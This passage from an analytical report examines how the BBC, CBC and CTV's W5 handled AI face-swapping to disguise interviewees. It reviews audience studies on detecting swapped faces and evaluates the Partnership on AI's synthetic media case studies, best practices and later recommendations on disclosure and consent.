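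*W5* created fictional faces by blending each person's real face with a computer-generated one, keeping the real expressions. The caption "digitally altered face", which is about as vague as the BBC's, appeared on screen every time, and a voice-over explained the alteration.

*W5* said nobody could use AI to unmask the survivors, because the real face "simply isn't there anymore". That may be true of reversing the process, but a blended face could still resemble the real one it starts from, and *W5* did not report testing whether acquaintances could recognise anyone. It also described one interviewee as the former wife of a suspect whom it named, so people who knew the couple could identify her despite the disguise. According to *W5*, the survivors "feel seen, but not exposed", which is encouraging, though as with the AA film, the claim comes from the programme makers.

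CTV made the distinction between documentary and news that CBC rejects. *W5* chose not to use the faces in shorter reports for *CTV National News*, and considered the technology appropriate only "outside of the news division". It acknowledged legitimate concerns at a time when trust in the media is falling, but did not explain why these mattered more in a bulletin. One plausible reason is that a short report leaves less room for explanation. *W5* also departed from the practice of the large Canadian news organisations that Patterson and Tailleur examined, which ban AI-generated photography and video outright.

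### What viewers notice and feel

CBC asked for research on how audiences perceive synthetic media, and the BBC had not measured what its viewers thought. A 2024 study by Wöhler and colleagues provides some figures. They compared black boxes, blurring and face swapping in 360-degree videos, which let the viewer look in any direction. They filmed 16 scenes in shopping districts, parks and tourist spots, cut each to 30 seconds and removed the sound. In the face-swapped versions, every passer-by whose face the software detected got the same computer-generated face.

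Twenty people in the United States watched clips on ordinary screens, and another 20, at the researchers' university in Japan, watched in headsets. Each person saw four unaltered clips and four with each technique. After every clip, they had to say whether the faces were disguised and, if so, how.

| Type of clip | Correct answers, screen | Correct answers, headset |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 91.25% | 96.25% |
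| Blurring | 86.25% | 85% |
| Face swapping | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| Unaltered | 58.7% | 87.5% |

The participants knew that some clips would contain swapped faces and had seen an example, yet they missed most of them. Twelve of the 40 identified none. This supports CBC's point that a replaced face looks real in a way that a blur does not. It also suggests that one announcement at the start of a programme is not enough, and that the BBC and *W5* were right to caption every appearance.

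Participants watching on screens also misjudged about four in ten of the unaltered clips. Perhaps people who know that faces may be false start to doubt real ones, which would be a serious problem for a news organisation. But the headset group made this mistake much less often, and the online participants may have paid less attention.

On screens, people found face swapping the most pleasant technique but did not clearly prefer it to blurring. Of the 20 people interviewed in the headset group, 12 recommended blurring, six recommended face swapping and two would accept either. Six of the 20 wondered whether face swapping had hidden people well enough, because they could not see the swap. Three said blurring was familiar because television often uses it, which fits CBC's preference for methods that audiences already understand.

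The detection results probably apply best to a television interview, because the researchers found similar rates in earlier work on portrait videos. A caption would remove most of the difficulty of detection for anyone who read it. The preference results apply poorly, because the clips show silent strangers in public places and so don't show whether viewers sympathise with a disguised speaker or believe them.

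An earlier experiment that Wöhler and colleagues summarise is closer to the broadcasters' problem. Participants watched interviews in which the speaker had an AI-generated visual style, a conventional disguise or no disguise, and answered questions about empathy and seeing things from the speaker's point of view. They responded similarly to the AI-styled and conventionally disguised interviews, but differently to the undisguised ones. A realistic human face might do better than a visual style, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI disguise will preserve empathy just because it preserves expressions.

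Face swapping may not fully preserve those either. The study *Detecting deepfakes through emotion* used software to compare expressions in face-swapped videos with those in the originals, and found that the swapped versions generally showed less emotion, including negative emotion. That matters for interviews about addiction or rape, where much of the emotion is negative. But a heavy blur would presumably lose far more emotion than a face swap.

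General surveys about AI in news are less useful. Patterson and Tailleur cite a 2025 Reuters Institute study in which 62% of respondents were comfortable with entirely human-made content and only 12% with news made entirely by AI. Neither figure covers an interview with a real person whose face has been replaced.

*Deep-privacy in documentaries*, presented at a media management conference in Rome in June 2025, is the research that most directly addresses the disagreement. It concerned how AI face anonymisation affects empathy and the credibility of sources in documentaries, which is nearly what the BBC and CBC needed to know. The published abstract gives no sample, method or findings.

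## What PAI concluded from its supporters' cases

On 12 March 2024, PAI published eleven cases, including the BBC's and CBC's, along with a review of them by PAI's Claire Leibowicz and Christian Cardona. The ten launch partners each supplied one case, and PAI wrote the eleventh, about synthetic media in elections.

Each organisation chose its own subject and filled in an open template. The Partnership on AI found that this produced very uneven accounts, even though it "pushed emphatically for more detail". TikTok described its labelling policy in general, while CBC described one interview. Leibowicz and Cardona particularly liked cases in which an organisation admitted changing its mind, such as OpenAI's account of its decisions about detecting AI-written text.

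PAI called the collection of cases "in essence, case law" that others could consult when facing a similar problem. The comparison is generous, because a judge hears from both sides, whereas PAI's supporters described and assessed their own conduct.

### The seven best practices

Leibowicz and Cardona drew seven best practices from the cases and grouped them under three themes.

| Theme | Best practice |
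|---|---|
| Creative and malicious content | 1. Builders and creators should moderate content, so that the job does not fall only on distributors. |
| | 2. Organisations should balance expression against safety and document how they decide borderline cases. |
| Disclosure | 3. Builders and creators should add indirect disclosure that distributors can use to identify synthetic content. |
| | 4. Labels need broader public education to be effective. |
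| | 5. Creators should label creative uses too, but differently from purely informational content. |
| Consent | 6. Creators should seek consent to use real people's likenesses, even when the people themselves cannot give it. |
| | 7. Satirists should weigh power, public status and possible harm when they decide how to handle consent. |

PAI used the BBC's case only for the disclosure theme. It took its lessons on consent mainly from WITNESS and from D-ID, which had animated victims of domestic violence with their families' agreement. WITNESS wanted the Framework to encourage consent whenever a real person's likeness is part of "the input or output" of the AI process. That wording would cover the people who supplied the replacement faces for the Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) film, though PAI did not note this.

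### Labels and public education

The argument for the fourth best practice is that a label's effect depends on what people already believe. Someone who distrusts the organisation applying it, or who does not know what AI can do to a picture, may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate label. OpenAI worried that the public and policymakers would trust provenance signals too much. Adobe expected trivial AI edits to become so common that it would be hard to say what a label, or the lack of one, meant. PAI suggested working with libraries and other trusted local institutions, but conceded that people who call for public education rarely describe how it would work or what it achieves.

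PAI attributed CBC's refusal partly to the public's unfamiliarity with synthetic media, which it found understandable, and added that the BBC "did not consider this to be a concern". That makes the BBC sound more confident than it was, because the BBC had not checked whether viewers understood its notices.

PAI's account of CBC's case is also incomplete. PAI cited limited public understanding and the software provider's failure to take responsibility for its product, which could be solved by teaching the public and improving the software. It left out CBC's reluctance to invent identities, which neither step would remove, and so made the disagreement between the broadcasters look more temporary than it probably is. PAI's original list of cases also described both broadcasters' cases as decisions about concealing "a news source's identity", although the AA members were contributors to a documentary.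 PAI corrected this in the version it released that July.

### Labels on creative work

PAI wanted creative uses labelled because a well-meant project can still mislead people. Respeecher, a voice-cloning company whose work includes films, objected that labelling a character's voice as synthetic could spoil the audience's immersion. PAI proposed making the label part of the work, citing the narration and captions in the AA film and the halos in *Welcome to Chechnya*.

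This works well for those two films, but PAI also wrote that labels should not jeopardise a project's "storytelling or artistic goals", and the creator usually decides whether they do. Creators have an obvious interest in a discreet label. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) quotes a media executive who said that broadcasters and platforms are jealous of "every square inch of real estate on the screen". PAI also did not explain where a documentary belongs. The AA film was storytelling, but viewers were meant to believe its interviewees, which is a reason to hold it to the stricter standard for informational content.

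### The later cases

PAI narrowed its next round of cases to direct disclosure. In November, the Partnership on AI (2024) released five cases, from Meta, Microsoft, the image-authentication company Truepic, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and researchers at Stanford. It had previewed the findings in *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*. Many people take an AI label to mean that something is false, even when the platform intends only to describe how it was made. One platform found that many users did not know they had used AI, so it could not rely on them to label their own posts.

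PAI therefore recommended focusing prominent labels on "material" edits, which change what the content conveys. Its *Towards Responsible AI Content* lists photorealistic content as typically material, along with edits that show a person saying something they did not say. A face swap in an interview qualifies because it is photorealistic, and arguably also because it shows the owner of the replacement face saying someone else's words. Colour correction normally would not be material, though PAI pointed out that changing a politician's skin colour would be.

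Thorn and the Stanford researchers pointed out the limits of the whole approach. Labels do little about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, because its makers can remove disclosure mechanisms and it does harm even when nobody is deceived.

The last three cases, from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa, followed in March 2025. According to PAI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, Google had considered the risk that labelling some content leads people to assume that everything unlabelled is authentic. A broadcaster that captions altered faces runs the same risk if it forgets a caption. Code for Africa examined an AI-generated video of South Africa's flag burning, which a political party distributed without disclosure weeks before the 2024 election. Code for Africa wanted newsrooms to train their staff, update their policies and disclose all AI-generated or edited content. This disclosure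 standard is stricter than PAI's preference for concentrating on material edits.

### What PAI recommended to broadcasters in 2025

On 17 June 2025 Leibowicz and Cardona published 30 recommendations based on the cases from all 18 supporters. The Partnership on AI marked which groups each one applies to and acknowledged that the sample was limited.

Several of PAI's recommendations address gaps in the BBC's case. PAI says distributors should regularly research whether people in different demographic groups and regions understand disclosures, and should test how they respond to labels, watermarks and metadata. For the AA film, this would have meant finding out whether viewers understood "digitally altered". PAI did not set a minimum level of understanding, so a broadcaster could run the test, get a poor result and still have followed the recommendation.

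The Partnership on AI also says media organisations should publish policies that explain when they do and do not use synthetic media. It wants these policies to include specific examples, regular compliance reports and a way to appeal. The BBC and CBC have published rules on replacing faces. Compliance reports would be more demanding, because a broadcaster would have to publish how well it had followed its own rules.

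Finally, PAI recommended internal audits and suggested that organisations "consider third-party verification for high-stakes applications". It did not define "high-stakes", but disguising someone who would be in danger if recognised surely counts. An outside assessor could examine material a broadcaster may have good reason not to publish, such as consent forms and how it stores the original footage. Commercial certification is becoming available, as ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* announces, but a general certificate of responsible AI use would not necessarily involve checking a particular disguise.

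### How much the cases prove

Supporters chose their own cases, so they could easily pick one that had gone well, or at least not badly. The BBC chose a film it regarded as a success, and CBC chose a project it had stopped before anything could go wrong. Nobody audited the supporters' accounts. All the organisations had volunteered to support the Framework, so the collection cannot show how it works for reluctant or indifferent companies.

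Some of the best practices also rest on what supporters wanted other people to do. PAI supported the third, on indirect disclosure, with statements from TikTok and Bumble that wider use of provenance signals would help them detect synthetic content. These statements are good evidence of demand, but they do not show that the signals work at scale. In November 2026, Castellanos and Santos wrote on behalf of WITNESS in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content still carries no provenance information.

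PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, claimed more for the collection in *PAI Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, saying PAI was demonstrating how the Framework "can inform and improve governance in real-world situations". To show improvement, PAI would have needed to compare what organisations did before and after they joined. Its 2025 summary gives some examples, such as a newsroom that "better grasped" how to fit AI risks into its existing standards, but no measurements.

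The cases are more useful as a record of how organisations reason than as evidence for their factual claims. Readers can judge CBC's argument about false identities for themselves, so the lack of an audit doesn't weaken it. They have to rely much more on trust in the organisation for factual claims, such as the BBC's statement that everyone understood the process.

### Whether voluntary guidance is a facade

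Leibowicz and Cardona raised the main objection to their own project. Critics argue that voluntary frameworks give an appearance of rigour without commitment, and that technology companies promote them to keep governments from regulating. Leibowicz and Cardona wrote that the second charge "is often true".

PAI defended the Framework by arguing that supporters needed guidance before governments could write detailed rules, and that lawmakers could later draw on practices organisations had already tried. PAI could not force anyone to follow the Framework, but it could insist that each supporter publish a case study, which would help civil society hold that organisation to its commitments. It presented the Framework and the case studies as a complement to law.

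The reporting requirement had some effect, since all 18 supporters delivered a case. But it only obliged them to publish something, and the BBC met it without saying whose faces it had used or what it had told the interviewees. PAI hoped that civil society groups outside its membership would eventually be able to test the cases and press for more detail. That would have strengthened PAI's defence considerably, because the groups could have asked the BBC about both.

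People who worked with PAI were divided over voluntary commitments. For the 2025 study, Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from organisations that had taken part in the Framework or the earlier Deepfake Detection Challenge, and ten policymakers who had not. One industry participant said of voluntary commitments, "They are not effective at motivating action of any kind". Another called them an important first step towards agreement that could feed into legislation. A policymaker dismissed them as "all bogus" because nobody enforces them. A civil society participant thought PAI had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy but kept "just enough distance" from it. Leibowicz concluded that voluntary guidance can inform regulation but cannot replace it.

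Leibowicz led the Framework and knew many of the interviewees, and disclosed both facts. These ties probably biased the study in PAI's favour, which makes the harsh comments more significant. But the charge of delaying regulation is weaker against the BBC than against a technology company, because Ofcom already regulated the BBC's programmes.

### Whether PAI revised the Framework

PAI promised to revise the Framework every year. In March 2024 it listed six changes that the cases had suggested:

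- asking organisations to use more than one method of disclosure
- calling for standard methods that work across different systems
- explaining how to label different kinds of creative work
- advising on the likenesses of people who are dead or missing
- advising on consent from real people whose images are included
- defining when something is "synthetic enough" to need direct disclosure

Later in 2024, PAI again promised updates, possibly covering AI agents, and in March 2025 it said it would add the lessons of the cases "in the coming months". Yet in August 2026 its website still listed the twenty practices as worded in 2023, with none of the six changes. Some of the ideas appeared in the 2025 recommendations, including layered disclosure and consulting the families of the dead. PAI had planned to clarify the threshold for disclosure, but in 2025 it asked the industry and others to establish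 one.

The BBC could have pushed for a revision. PAI's AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee can call for a review at any time, and both the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were members when Meedan joined.

The yearly cases also ended with the March 2025 round. PAI said it was ending the collection "in its current format". The BBC never supplied a second case, although its in-house face-swapping tool would have been an ideal subject. The BBC could have reported what it had learned since the AA film and whether controlling the software had solved the problems it raised in 2024.

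PAI has not answered the BBC's question about whether an organisation that both creates and distributes synthetic media has extra duties. PAI's review described the BBC as both, but none of the six planned changes addressed dual roles. The 2025 recommendations help a little, because an organisation with both roles can combine the items marked for each. For example, PAI recommends audience testing for distributors but not for creators, so the BBC should do it as a distributor. However, the broadcaster would still be checking its own decisions.

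### PAI's work since the review

In August 2025 PAI launched a programme on AI and human connection, which it describes in *How Can AI Fortify Informed and Connected Communities?* The programme builds on PAI's media work but is largely about how people relate to AI systems.

PAI's main contribution on synthetic media in 2026 was to the European Union's code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. It joined the working groups and submitted comments, summarised in *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*. It supported combining watermarks, fingerprinting and signed metadata, and wanted a standard icon that would lead viewers to further information. It also asked for research on how different groups understand labels. It proposed a public repository of case studies to develop norms for creative work, and cited the BBC's case study as one of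 its models.

The final code came with a set of EU icons, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*. PAI cannot take much credit for these, because the draft already included a common icon. The first draft, like the Framework, also called for disclosure signals in AI models themselves. A later draft dropped this, a change PAI disliked but failed to prevent.

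The code is voluntary, but unlike the Framework, it can help signatories show that they comply with the AI Act's transparency rules if the European Commission and the EU's AI Board judge it adequate. PAI had noted that Meta was staying out of a similar effort. In July, Reinisch (2026) confirmed in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta would sign this code, and named PAI among the forums where Meta works on the problem with other companies.
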